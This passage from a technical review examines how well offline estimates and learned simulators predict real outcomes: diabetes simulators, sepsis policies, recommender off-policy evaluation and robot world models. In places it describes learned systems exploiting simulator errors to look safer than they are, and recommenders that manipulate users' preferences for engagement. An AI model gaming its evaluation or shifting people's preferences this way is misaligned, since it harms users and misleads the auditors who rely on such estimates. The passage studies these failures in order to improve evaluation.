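The most direct way to check an estimate is to let the policy treat patients and compare the results with the estimate. Few studies report both. Gao and colleagues did so for deep brain stimulation in four people with Parkinson's disease, but doctors had already screened the policies for safety. None of the sepsis studies above compares its estimate with outcomes in patients treated by the learned policy, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown.

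Learned policies have been used to treat patients in other areas of medicine. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a trial in which a learned policy guided insulin doses for 16 hospital patients. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have come from ordinary hospital care. It was also too small to rule out serious harm. Even if none of 16 patients suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 17%.

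A hospital needs a larger trial to test a smaller claimed benefit. If the AI Clinician could halve a death rate of 16.4%, a much smaller benefit than its estimated value implies, a randomised trial with about 250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the stroke policy's adjusted gain of 0.0025 would require about 200,000 patients in each group. Because large claimed benefits can be tested in relatively small trials, a regulator has little reason to accept them on patient records alone. Detecting a rare harm might still require a far larger trial.

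Zhao argues that more evidence should be required when an agent's actions are more immediate and irreversible. A system that suggests research ideas needs less evidence than one that controls a drug pump. When a system advises doctors, they may accept some recommendations and reject others, so the policy that affects patients is a combination of doctor and software. Records from before the software was introduced contain no examples of that combined policy. An estimate that assumes doctors always follow the advice could miss harm from accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice.

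## What happened when a regulator accepted simulated patients?

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova had built the simulator mainly from physiological equations, not by training a network on hospital records. Insulin controllers tested on it later went to trials in people, so researchers could compare simulated outcomes with real ones, which nobody has done for the sepsis policies. The real patients had far more episodes of low blood glucose than the simulated ones.

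People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. Engineers call this closed-loop control. Too little insulin damages blood vessels over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which is immediately dangerous because the brain depends on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply.

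Before 2008, regulators required developers to test such systems on animals first. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) mentions one system that researchers tried on 8 dogs and then on 10 people. The simulator's developers argued that a large simulated population would represent the differences between patients better than a few animals could.

### Equations, subjects and devices

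The simulator follows glucose from the stomach through the gut and blood into the tissues, and insulin from under the skin into the blood and liver. It has 13 differential equations, which describe how these quantities change from moment to moment, and 35 parameters. For example, the rate at which the liver releases glucose is

release = k₁ − k₂ × (glucose in the blood) − k₃ × (delayed insulin action)

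The parameter k₃ measures how strongly a person's liver responds to insulin. A simulated subject is one complete set of parameter values.

Ordinary blood tests cannot determine these values. If glucose rises after a meal, the cause might be fast digestion, high output from the liver or slow uptake by the tissues. Visentin (2016) explains in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* that many combinations of parameters can fit the same glucose and insulin measurements. The developers avoided this problem by using data from 204 people who had eaten a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while researchers infused two other labelled forms into their blood. The labels separately showed how much glucose came from the meal, how much came from the liver and how much the tissues used, so the developers could fit each part of the model to its own measured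 flow.

None of the 204 people had diabetes, so the developers replaced the model's pancreas with injected insulin and changed some average values, such as the liver's output. They assumed that the parameters varied between patients as they did between healthy people. They then drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random from the resulting distributions.

The simulator also imitates the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the delivery of two insulin pumps. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (*In Silico Preclinical Trials*, 2009) compared simulated errors for one sensor with those of 56 real sensors and found no significant difference. They also simulated an accident that nobody could ethically test on patients, in which a pump empties its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. Glucose would fall from 110 to 70 mg/dL in about 38 minutes in a subject with very high insulin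 sensitivity, but would take more than two hours in one with very low sensitivity.

### What the acceptance covered

The FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008. On 17 April it allowed a human trial of a closed-loop controller whose developers had tested the algorithm only in simulation (dates from Cobelli, 2022, *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*).

Kovatchev and colleagues cautioned that it would be premature to claim FDA approval, because the agency had accepted the simulator only for certain preclinical experiments. They added that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. Later papers often overlook the difference between acceptance and approval. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, for instance, describes the simulator as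 FDA-approved.

The simulator replaced animal trials, which were meant to stop bad controllers before they reached people. This screening does not require an accurate probability of harm, because if a dangerous controller passed, doctors could still discover the problem in a small hospital trial with frequent blood tests.

In a programme run by a diabetes charity, developers could submit a controller for grading to the Jaeb Center, a separate organisation that held a full copy of the simulator and answered "yes", "no" or "revise". Between March 2008 and August 2014 the programme evaluated 140 versions of algorithms from about 16 projects, or nearly nine per project. Revising a controller after a failed test is sensible, but a controller that passes on the ninth attempt may have been partly fitted to the peculiarities of the simulated subjects.

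### More hypoglycaemia in real patients

Before the regulator accepted the simulator, the developers had checked that it could reproduce the spread of patients' responses to insulin, glucose traces from children with diabetes, and moderate hypoglycaemia that researchers had induced in adults. *The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was still much more frequent in closed-loop trials than in the simulated subjects. This was a serious error because a controller could look safer in simulation than it was.

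Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe the revision that the developers submitted to the FDA in 2013. The main change concerned how quickly tissues take up glucose under the influence of insulin:

uptake = [V₀ + V × X × (1 + r × risk)] × G / (K + G)

Here X is the action of insulin, G is the glucose in the tissues, and V₀, V, r and K are constants for each subject. The 2008 version had no risk term, so uptake slowed as glucose fell, which helped protect simulated subjects from very low levels. But experiments on patients had shown that insulin becomes more effective when glucose is low. In the 2013 version, the risk term is zero while blood glucose is at or above the subject's normal level, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. The effect of insulin doubles if r × risk reaches 1.

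The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it gets too low, and made the glucagon response weaker in subjects who had been diabetic for longer. They lowered the subjects' average baseline glucose from about 140 to 120 mg/dL to match the target in recent trials, which also left less room for glucose to fall. They rejected randomly drawn subjects whose parameters were physiologically implausible.

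### How the 2014 study compared real and simulated patients

The 2014 study used 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each spent two periods of 22 hours in hospital, one with their usual insulin therapy and one partly under closed-loop control. They ate dinner and breakfast in each period, which gave 96 glucose traces. For each trace, the researchers gave all 100 simulated adults the same meal and insulin as the real patient, then chose the simulated adult whose glucose matched best. Visentin gives the detailed results.

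| | Patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of hypoglycaemia | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Average share of time in hypoglycaemia | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Match in hypoglycaemia accurate or harmlessly wrong | | 86% | 41% |

At normal and high glucose levels, both versions scored above 99% on the last measure. An auditor who pooled all the readings could easily have missed the fault, because patients spent only 4% of the time in hypoglycaemia.

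The result for the 2008 version is especially bad because the researchers chose the best match from 100 subjects for every trace and still found only about half as many episodes as the patients had. The matching also makes the 2013 version's success less impressive, since nobody can choose the best match before a trial has happened. The study shows that the simulated population contains subjects who resemble real patients for a few hours, but not that the whole population would have predicted how often hypoglycaemia occurred.

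No simulated adult could match the same patient at both dinner and breakfast. The amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin should cover also differed by an average of 67% between the patients and their matched subjects, although Visentin attributes part of this gap to patients whose settings were poor.

The study also did not test the feedback loop between glucose and dosing. Each simulated subject received the real patient's recorded doses, regardless of the simulated glucose. When a controller sets doses inside the simulator, errors in predicted glucose also change the doses, so the errors can compound. A model that predicts glucose accurately under recorded doses might still be inaccurate when a controller reacts to its predictions.

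### From one meal to one day

Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only. Simulated subjects in these versions responded to the same meal in the same way at breakfast and at dinner, so simulations of a whole day were unrealistic.

Visentin next fitted the model to 141 traces from 47 patients who ate three meals in a day. The fit was poor until both digestion and insulin sensitivity could vary between meals. The fitted parameters mostly agreed with those in the simulator, but this is weak confirmation because the fitting method favoured values close to the simulator's. A separate study with labelled glucose measured how insulin sensitivity changed over the day in 20 patients. Visentin sorted these patients into seven patterns and assigned one pattern to each simulated subject, so each pattern is based on about three people.

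Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, describe a version that reproduces how glucose varies over a day, including its rise at night. Visentin and colleagues had to leave out the data recorded after exercise, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator does not model physical activity.

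Researchers have also used the simulator for more ambitious purposes. One application Cobelli lists is the FDA's 2016 decision to let patients choose insulin doses from Dexcom G5 sensor readings without a confirming finger-prick test. The simulations covered 40,000 combinations of physiology, behaviour and awareness of hypoglycaemia. A trial large enough to include the sensor's rarest errors would have been almost impossible, so simulation was a reasonable choice. But the 40,000 combinations came from only 200 physiologies, and adding more combinations could not reveal a reaction that the simulator's equations leave out.

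*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 study of faster-acting insulins that used 100 simulated adults. The simulated insulin levels matched measurements from patients, but the researchers had calibrated the model to those same measurements. The FDA's acceptance of the simulator in 2008 was not evidence that the simulator's new insulin component was accurate.

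### Testing learned insulin controllers

Researchers now use the simulator to test controllers that learn their dosing rules. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines deep reinforcement learning with a more conventional controller and tests the result on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children. It uses Simglucose, an open-source version with 30 subjects instead of 300. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* uses a commercial version with 33 subjects and no daily variation in insulin sensitivity. Evidence about one version does not automatically apply to another, so a regulator should ask which one a developer used.

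Learned controllers also need a more accurate simulator than hand-designed ones, because training can exploit the simulator's errors. With the 2008 equations, for example, training would favour aggressive doses, because simulated subjects were less likely than patients to become hypoglycaemic. The doses would then wrongly appear safe when the controller was tested in the same simulator.

Balmus and colleagues cite the developers' report that six closed-loop algorithms have advanced to clinical practice since 2008, and that two of them have clearance in both the United States and Europe. This is good evidence that the simulator helped useful controllers reach patients. To judge the simulator as a safety test, a regulator would also need to know how many controllers passed in simulation and then did badly in people.

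### Could a model learned only from records earn the same trust?

One advantage of the simulator, which a neural network trained on patient records would usually lack, is that its equations fix the direction of important effects. Suppose that every 10 grams of carbohydrate raise a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, every unit of insulin lowers it by 30 mg/dL, and the patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. In the records, each extra unit of insulin then accompanies a net rise of 10 mg/dL. A network without data on meals would learn that insulin raises glucose, and a controller trained with that network as its simulator might give insulin to a hypoglycaemic patient.

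If the patient never varied the proportion, the data could not separate the two effects, even with the meals recorded. Real patients do vary it, but often for reasons that nobody records, such as planned exercise. The measurements with labelled glucose separated the effects directly. Sepsis records contain nothing comparable, so a dynamics model has to infer a drug's effect from the choices of doctors who were reacting to the patient's condition.

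Hypoglycaemia would be particularly hard to learn from records. Patients who notice it usually eat sugar, and their glucose recovers. If they don't record the snack, the network will learn that low glucose corrects itself, and it will underestimate the danger as the 2008 simulator did.

The equations for low glucose were wrong for five years, so physiological knowledge was not enough by itself. But each term had a physical meaning, so the developers could trace the fault to the action of insulin and study it separately. They checked the new term on 32 patients in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. Developers could retrain a neural network on new trial data, but they would find it harder to tell whether the same fault remained in situations the trial had not covered.

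The simulator's narrow use also helped. It predicts one well-understood quantity over hours, and its predictions can be checked against sensor readings every few minutes. A sepsis model has to predict many interacting measurements over days, and the outcome that matters most, death, occurs at most once per patient. The developers found their error only because people had used the controllers, so a model that nobody has compared with the results of a new policy may contain a similar undetected error.

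### Combining equations with learning

A hybrid model could keep the known physiology and learn only what it leaves out:

change in glucose = physiological equations + learned correction

For example, the correction might learn the effect of exercise from patients' sensor data. The developer can limit its size, or require that extra insulin never raises predicted glucose. Where records are scarce, the correction can shrink to zero, so that the model uses the equations alone. This is safer than an unconstrained network's extrapolation, but only if the equations are right in those situations. A hybrid built on the 2008 equations, with few records of hypoglycaemia, would have kept their error.

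A more modest approach keeps the equations and fits their parameters to one person's records. Viceconti and colleagues call the result an in silico "clone" of the patient. Balmus and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 72 people in which researchers used such simulations to adjust insulin settings every two weeks. Participants who could experiment with their own simulated twin spent more time in the target glucose range. However, the participants were already using the treatment, so each adjustment could draw on data about how they had responded to the last. An auditor assessing a new agent before deployment has no such data.

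## Do offline estimates for recommender systems match what happens to users?

Platforms can check an offline estimate much more easily than hospitals can. A company can use its logs to estimate how a new recommender would perform, run the recommender on a random sample of users, and compare the results with the estimate. Platform logs can also record the probability of each action and all the reasons for choosing it, which hospital records generally do not.

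Platforms also have enough data to measure small effects. If users click on one recommendation in 1,000, a live test needs about 160 million recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative change in clicks. No hospital could collect that much data, but a large platform can do so within weeks.

Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* that even an A/B test only approximates a recommender's true goal, because a company can compare only what it can measure. They add that outsiders cannot repeat these tests or verify the results, since the systems are proprietary. A regulator may therefore see only the comparisons that companies choose to publish.

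### Criteo's 39 live tests

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) is one of the larger published comparisons of offline estimates with live results. It covers 39 past A/B tests, with a few hundred billion recommendations in total, from Criteo, an advertising company whose software chooses which products to show in online adverts. For each test, the researchers used logs from users who had seen the old system to estimate how much the new system would change clicks, then compared this estimate with the change in the live test.

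Each advert is a single decision, so importance weights multiply over the positions in the advert rather than over time. There are about 860 billion ways to choose and order six products from 100. If the new system were 10,000 times more likely than the old one to choose the product shown in each of the six positions, the weight for that advert would be 10²⁴.

Doubly robust estimation helped little. When the chance of a click is about one in 1,000, even a perfect estimate of it hardly predicts whether a particular user will click, so the correction term keeps almost all of its variance.

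The researchers therefore capped the weights. When rewards are never negative, this makes the estimate too low on average, by at most

largest possible reward × share of the new system's choices with weights above the cap

In one test, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap that would let them detect a 1% change in clicks. No cap worked, because the variance was low enough only with a cap below about 100, and the upper bound on the bias was low enough only with a cap above 10²³. The true bias may be much smaller than this bound, but an auditor can't tell from the capped estimate.

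Capping reduces the weight of the choices that make the new system different, which engineers usually expect to be better. The capped estimate is close to the truth only if capping affects few choices or if those choices have very low rewards.

### How a better system can look worse

A common fix is to divide by the sum of the capped weights, as in weighted importance sampling. This assumes that the part of the new system's behaviour lost to capping would have performed as well as the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which that assumption reverses the result.

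Suppose 10% of customers are registered. Under the old system, registered customers earn the company an average reward of 10 and the others earn it 1, so the overall average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A new system raises the average reward from registered customers to 12 and changes nothing for the others, so its true value is 2.1.

The new system's choices for registered customers are very different from the old one's, and capping removes 30% of their weight. It removes none for the others. The capped estimate is

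0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.74

and the remaining weight is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 0.97. Dividing the two gives about 1.8, so the company would reject a real improvement.

The error arises because all the lost weight belonged to high-reward customers, but the division spreads the correction over all customers. Rescaling each group separately fixes this, giving an estimate of 0.84 / 0.07 = 12 for registered customers and 2.1 overall.

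If the numbers counted harmful incidents instead of rewards, and the 10% were vulnerable teenagers, the same arithmetic would make the new system appear safer than the old one even though it would cause more harm.

Gilotte and colleagues proposed two estimators that make the correction more local. One groups adverts by their predicted reward and rescales within each group. The other draws sample lists from the new system to estimate how much weight capping removes for each advert. The table compares both with the simpler methods, using a cap of 100. Precision is the share of predicted improvements that the live test confirmed, and the false-negative rate is the share of real improvements that the estimator missed.

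| Estimator | Correlation with live change | Precision | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Capped, rescaled overall | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Capped, rescaled by group | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Capped, rescaled for each advert | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

With only 39 tests, these correlations are uncertain. The 80% intervals are about ±0.35 for plain capping and ±0.13 for the best method. A correlation of 0.49 means the estimates account for about a quarter of the variation in the live results. Some of the remaining variation is chance in the live tests, so the best estimator may be somewhat more accurate than its correlation indicates.

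Gilotte and colleagues regard false negatives as much worse than false positives, because a false positive leads to one unnecessary A/B test while a false negative can make the company miss an improvement permanently. In a safety audit, false positives are worse. When the best estimator predicted that a system would improve clicks, the system had no clear effect or a negative one 44% of the time. The comparison also leaves out any system that the company rejected before a live test, so the estimators' accuracy on more unusual systems is unknown.

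### Predicting what users already chose

Academic researchers rarely have access to live tests or recorded probabilities. They more often hide some of the items that users chose and measure how well a recommender predicts them. A common score is nDCG, which is higher when the hidden items appear nearer the top of the recommended list.

Hidasi and Czapp say this accuracy is only loosely correlated with online performance. Even a perfect predictor would recommend only what users would have found without it. Common shortcuts make the scores even less reliable. For example, many researchers rank the hidden item against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. An item that the recommender ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 then has a more than 90% chance of appearing in the top 20. Another common mistake is splitting the records into training and test sets at random, which lets the recommender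 learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict.

### Users simulated by language models

Recent work replaces the user with a language model. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) infers a plausible age, occupation and personality from a real user's past ratings, and gives this profile to a language model along with a memory of the user's history. The model then browses pages of recommendations, chooses items, rates them and decides when to leave.

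Bougie and Watanabe, of the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, compared the simulator with 55 past A/B tests of food recommendations. The main outcome was the average number of pages users visited. Their company has since tested two more simulators on what appear to be the same 55 experiments. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict the next page and to explain why a person's choice was better than the alternatives. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, which also gives each simulated user a daily schedule, a location, a mood and a budget.

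The ContextSim comparison was sensibly designed. It used one simulated user for each real user in a test and gave the simulated users only information from before the test began. It then ran every recommendation strategy on them and compared the predicted page visits with the real ones. Each of the three papers charts its correlations, and in each chart the newest simulator has the highest correlation.

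All three papers use Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. A simulator that predicted every change to be ten times its real size could still have a correlation of 1. The results therefore support using simulators to choose which systems to test first, but not to estimate how large an effect will be.

Even the rankings may be less useful than they seem. The papers report correlations between simulated and real outcomes, but those outcomes could be the number of pages under each strategy rather than the difference between the strategies in a test. Suppose three tests had real averages of 3.0 and 3.1 pages, 5.0 and 5.1, and 7.0 and 7.1. A simulator that swapped the two numbers in each pair would rank the wrong strategy first in every test, yet its Spearman correlation would be 0.83. Criteo's researchers avoided this problem by correlating changes.

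Developers who test three generations of simulators on the same 55 experiments may also keep design choices that just happen to suit those experiments. The correlation would then be lower on new experiments.

### How large are the simulated effects?

Other results suggest that the size of a simulated effect depends heavily on the language model. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated film site where language models act as users who can see posters, open detail pages and become tired. They compared five recommendation algorithms using three language models. The algorithms ranked in the same order with all three models, from random recommendations to DeepFM, a neural network, but click rates differed greatly between models.

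| Language model | Clicks, random | Clicks, DeepFM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 45% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 29% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 54% | 1.9 |

An auditor who used GPT-4o-mini would conclude that DeepFM more than triples clicks, while one who used either of the other two models would estimate that it almost doubles them. Zhang and colleagues present the simulator as a possible alternative to A/B tests, but the results they label "Real-World" measure accuracy, using nDCG and one other metric, rather than changes in a live test.

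AlignUSER comes closer than SimUSER to matching people's overall behavior. In records of online shopping, people viewed an average of 5.3 pages per session, compared with 5.1 for AlignUSER and 4.6 for SimUSER. AlignUSER's purchase rate was 2.5 percentage points away from the real one, while SimUSER's was off by 9.9 points. However, AlignUSER predicted a person's exact next action only 51% of the time. If a typical change is around 1% of the existing rate, an error of 2.5 points would also hide most of the effects companies look for.

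The best evidence that simulators are useful comes from deployment. Bougie and Watanabe used SimUSER to choose settings for a real recommender. Users then went through an average of 3.87 pages before leaving, compared with 3.21 under the original settings and 3.26 under settings chosen by nDCG. The ContextSim paper reports 4.15 pages for settings chosen with ContextSim, a newer simulator.

The ContextSim paper's figures for the other three settings are identical to those published in 2025, so the new settings may have run later. If so, part of the gain could come from a change in season or in the users. The outcome also measures only engagement, and people could view more pages because they enjoyed the recommendations or because they had trouble finding a meal.

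### When the logs reward something else

An offline estimate can also fail because it measures the wrong outcome. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) studies recommenders that choose a whole list of items, such as a playlist. It uses records from Spotify and a news site to rank six recommenders with two off-policy estimators, then compares these rankings with scores that emphasise either accuracy or the diversity of the list.

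Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The two estimators scored 0.80 and 1.00 for accuracy, but −0.40 and −0.20 for diversity. A score of −0.40 means about 70% of the pairs of recommenders were in the wrong order. Six recommenders are too few for these results to be statistically significant, but the reversal was significant when the researchers extended the comparison to 30 versions.

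Bonin and colleagues attribute the reversal to logs dominated by popular items. The estimators learned which lists contained items users had chosen, and those lists tended to be less diverse.

Bonin and colleagues also tested a language model that read pairs of lists and judged which one would suit a user better. It scored 0.00 when the target was accuracy and 0.40 when it was diversity. Its results varied less with the target, but a score of zero means its ranking was no better than chance. They recommend using the model to screen candidates before a live test, but did not run one themselves.

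An auditor can calculate diversity directly from the recommended lists. Distress, compulsive use and changes in belief are harder to estimate because they depend on how people respond to the recommendations.

### Harms that a live test can miss

A/B tests cannot reveal a harm that the company does not measure. TikTok's reported safeguard experiment, for example, was designed around core metrics such as daily active users.

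Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company records them. Suppose a new feed raises the yearly rate of a serious injury from 10 to 12 per 100,000 users. A one-year test would need about 4.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and the new feed would injure about 86 more people during the test. An accurate estimate before deployment would be very valuable, but the company could not use its past A/B tests to check whether its estimates of such harms are accurate.

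Slow changes are also a problem for simulators. The AlignUSER and ContextSim papers both report experiments with fairly short sessions and say that continuous feeds might need additional components. The ContextSim paper adds that a simulator might have to model how preferences change, especially if developers use it to train systems that influence users over time.

### Estimating how a recommender changes its users

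Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change what people want, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. The researchers represent a user's current preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list of numbers x. The engagement is the dot product u·x, which is high when the two match.

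Nobody can observe u directly, so the method needs a choice model, an assumption about how preferences produce clicks. Carroll and colleagues assume that

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of the list made up of x) × e^(β u·x)

where β measures how consistently the user picks the most engaging item. If β is 1 and two equally common items differ by one unit of engagement, the user is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the better one. The estimate then takes four steps:

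1. Train a neural network on users' histories to output the probabilities of different preferences at the next step. The choice model turns these into predicted clicks, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the clicks in the records.
2. Give the network a real user's history, so that it can estimate that user's current preferences.
3. Let the new recommender produce a list, draw a simulated choice from it, add both to the history and estimate the preferences again.
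4. Repeat for later steps and many users to see how preferences would change across the population.

This is a rollout in a learned dynamics model, so the problems with coverage and compounding error described earlier apply. The network has to predict how users would respond to sequences of recommendations that no past system produced. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms' logs, which come from many different recommenders, will be varied enough for this.

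### Comparing with "safe shifts"

An auditor who can predict a change in preferences must still decide whether it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues name two outcomes that they consider relatively safe and treat a large departure from them as a warning, which avoids defining harm directly. In one, the user's initial preferences stay the same. In the other, they change as they would if the platform recommended items at random, which the researchers call a natural preference shift.

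They measure the departure by asking how engaging the user's chosen items would have been under the safe preferences:

distance = sum over steps of the average of (uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ)

Suppose a user scores a video at 0.9 after months with a new recommender but would have scored it at 0.2 after months of random recommendations. That step adds 0.7 to the distance.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Users with some preferences chose more predictably than others, so a recommender could do better by shifting users towards those preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one optimized only for the next choice. It also moved users much further from both reference points.

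The researchers then trained a recommender to maximise the sum of its engagement scores under users' current, initial and natural preferences. Its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

These figures come from recommenders trained and evaluated with the true simulated users. A platform would have to train and evaluate them with the learned model instead. The table compares the model's estimates of the three-part score with the true values.

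| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Engagement only | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With safe-shift terms | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| With safe-shift terms | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model separated the two manipulative recommenders from the other two, although it reversed the order of the two best, which were nearly equal. Its estimates were much less accurate for the manipulative recommenders, and it gave the worst one more than twice its true score. For that recommender, the part of the score based on natural preferences was −1.83 in reality but +1.48 in the model. The overestimate was larger for the manipulative recommender trained inside the model than for the one trained on the true users, as we would expect if training exploits the model's errors.

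An auditor could therefore use this method to compare recommenders, but not to apply an absolute limit. In this example, the most manipulative recommender would pass if the auditor required a score of at least 7.

### What if the choice model is wrong?

Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with an incorrect choice model, and its preference estimates were still nearly as accurate as those from a calculation that used the true preference dynamics. A worse choice model also predicted clicks less accurately, which is useful because a platform can observe clicks but not preferences.

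This is encouraging, but the test covered only limited errors in the choice model. A larger mistake might not show up in the clicks. Suppose a teenager keeps opening videos about hopelessness. One model could attribute this to a growing preference for them, and another to distress that makes them hard to ignore. Both could predict the next click equally well, but they have different implications for the teenager's welfare. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" describe momentary behaviour, not what people want in the long term.

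### What counts as a natural preference?

Carroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the choice of reference point when they ask what "naturally" means. Their ideal is a person who knows about all the available content and fully controls how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use random recommendations instead.

Random recommendations, however, depend on what the platform's catalogue contains, so they are not neutral. If 5% of the videos promoted extreme dieting, about 5% of a random feed would too, and the resulting change in a user's preferences would count as natural. Initial preferences have a similar problem, since an earlier recommender may already have shaped them.

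The comparison can also penalise good changes. A recommender that helped someone discover classical music would move that person away from both reference points. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they want the method to be cautious, but they warn against a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. A platform could reasonably investigate a large distance, but the distance alone does not establish whether the recommender is harmful or safe.

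### Theory and evidence about real users

Theoretical work has since examined when recommenders shift preferences unintentionally. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a common type of recommender that treats users' preferences as fixed, even though its recommendations gradually draw users towards the recommended items. Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what the population prefers. But the more it recommends items that already seem successful instead of trying others, the more it can polarise users.

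This matters for off-policy evaluation because a company may log each recommendation as a separate decision, as Criteo did. An estimate from such logs assumes that users would arrive with the same preferences under the new system, so it could predict the first day's clicks well and still miss a change in preferences that takes months.

Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2014 study of real users in which the range of films recommended to them narrowed over time, but those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. Narrowing therefore does not always harm users in an obvious way. Studies like this measure the effects of an existing recommender. To test Carroll and colleagues' method, a platform would have to predict the effects of a new recommender, run it, and then measure how users changed. Surveys would be a better measure than clicks, because a wrong choice model could lead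 the platform to misinterpret clicks in both the prediction and the result.

### Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measures

A platform may not want to wait a year to find out whether a recommender harms its users. One alternative is to use short-term measures, called surrogates, to predict the long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a general version of this, the surrogate index, in 2019. The company first uses older data to learn a function h that predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures S, such as visits, complaints and survey answers. It then runs a short experiment and calculates

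estimated long-term effect = average h(S) with the new system − average h(S) with the old one

Two especially important assumptions are that the new system affects the long-term outcome only through the measures in S, and that the relationship between S and the outcome is the same as in the older data.

Google has similarly used short-term measures. In 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described the company's long experiments on search adverts, which found that people learned to ignore adverts after seeing poor ones. The researchers built a model that predicted this long-term change from short-term measures, and Google used the findings when it halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. A short-term gain in clicks would have misled the company here. But the long-term outcome was still how people responded to adverts, which Google could measure in its own logs.

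Using surrogates to predict harm is riskier. Suppose that, in past data, people who watched ten more minutes of video a day scored one point higher on a well-being survey a year later, because they watched more when they enjoyed the videos. A new recommender then adds 20 minutes a day by showing upsetting videos that people find hard to stop watching. The surrogate index would predict a gain of two points even if well-being fell. Adding measures such as late-night use or reported regret could correct the prediction, but only if the past data included people harmed in this way.

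A company can test a surrogate on earlier experiments by comparing its predictions with outcomes a year later. This would give a regulator direct evidence of how accurate the surrogate is for the kinds of change tested in those experiments. But the method still can't estimate a new system's effects before deployment, because it requires short-term results from people who have used that system. An auditor without those results would first have to estimate them from logs.

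## How well do learned simulators predict the behaviour of robots and language-model agents?

Developers can estimate how an untested robot or language-model agent will perform by running it in a world model, a learned simulator that generates video or text, and scoring what happens with another learned model. For some robots, success rates estimated this way have come within a few percentage points of the real ones. But video world models are much worse at reproducing how robots fail, and the evidence for language-model agents comes mostly from comparisons of five data points.

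### A robot in a generated video

Suppose a robot has to put an orange in a bowl. The evaluation takes six steps:

1. Give the world model a real photograph of the starting scene.
2. Give the robot's policy the image and a written instruction, and let it choose the next few movements.
3. Have the world model generate the video frames that should follow those movements.
4. Return the new frames to the policy and repeat until the episode ends.
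5. Show some of the frames to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.
6. Repeat for many starting scenes and calculate the share of successes.

The estimate depends on learned dynamics and a learned reward instead of programmed physics and a programmed scoring rule. If an orange vanishes halfway through a simulated video, for example, the policy may react to its absence and the learned reward may score an impossible event.

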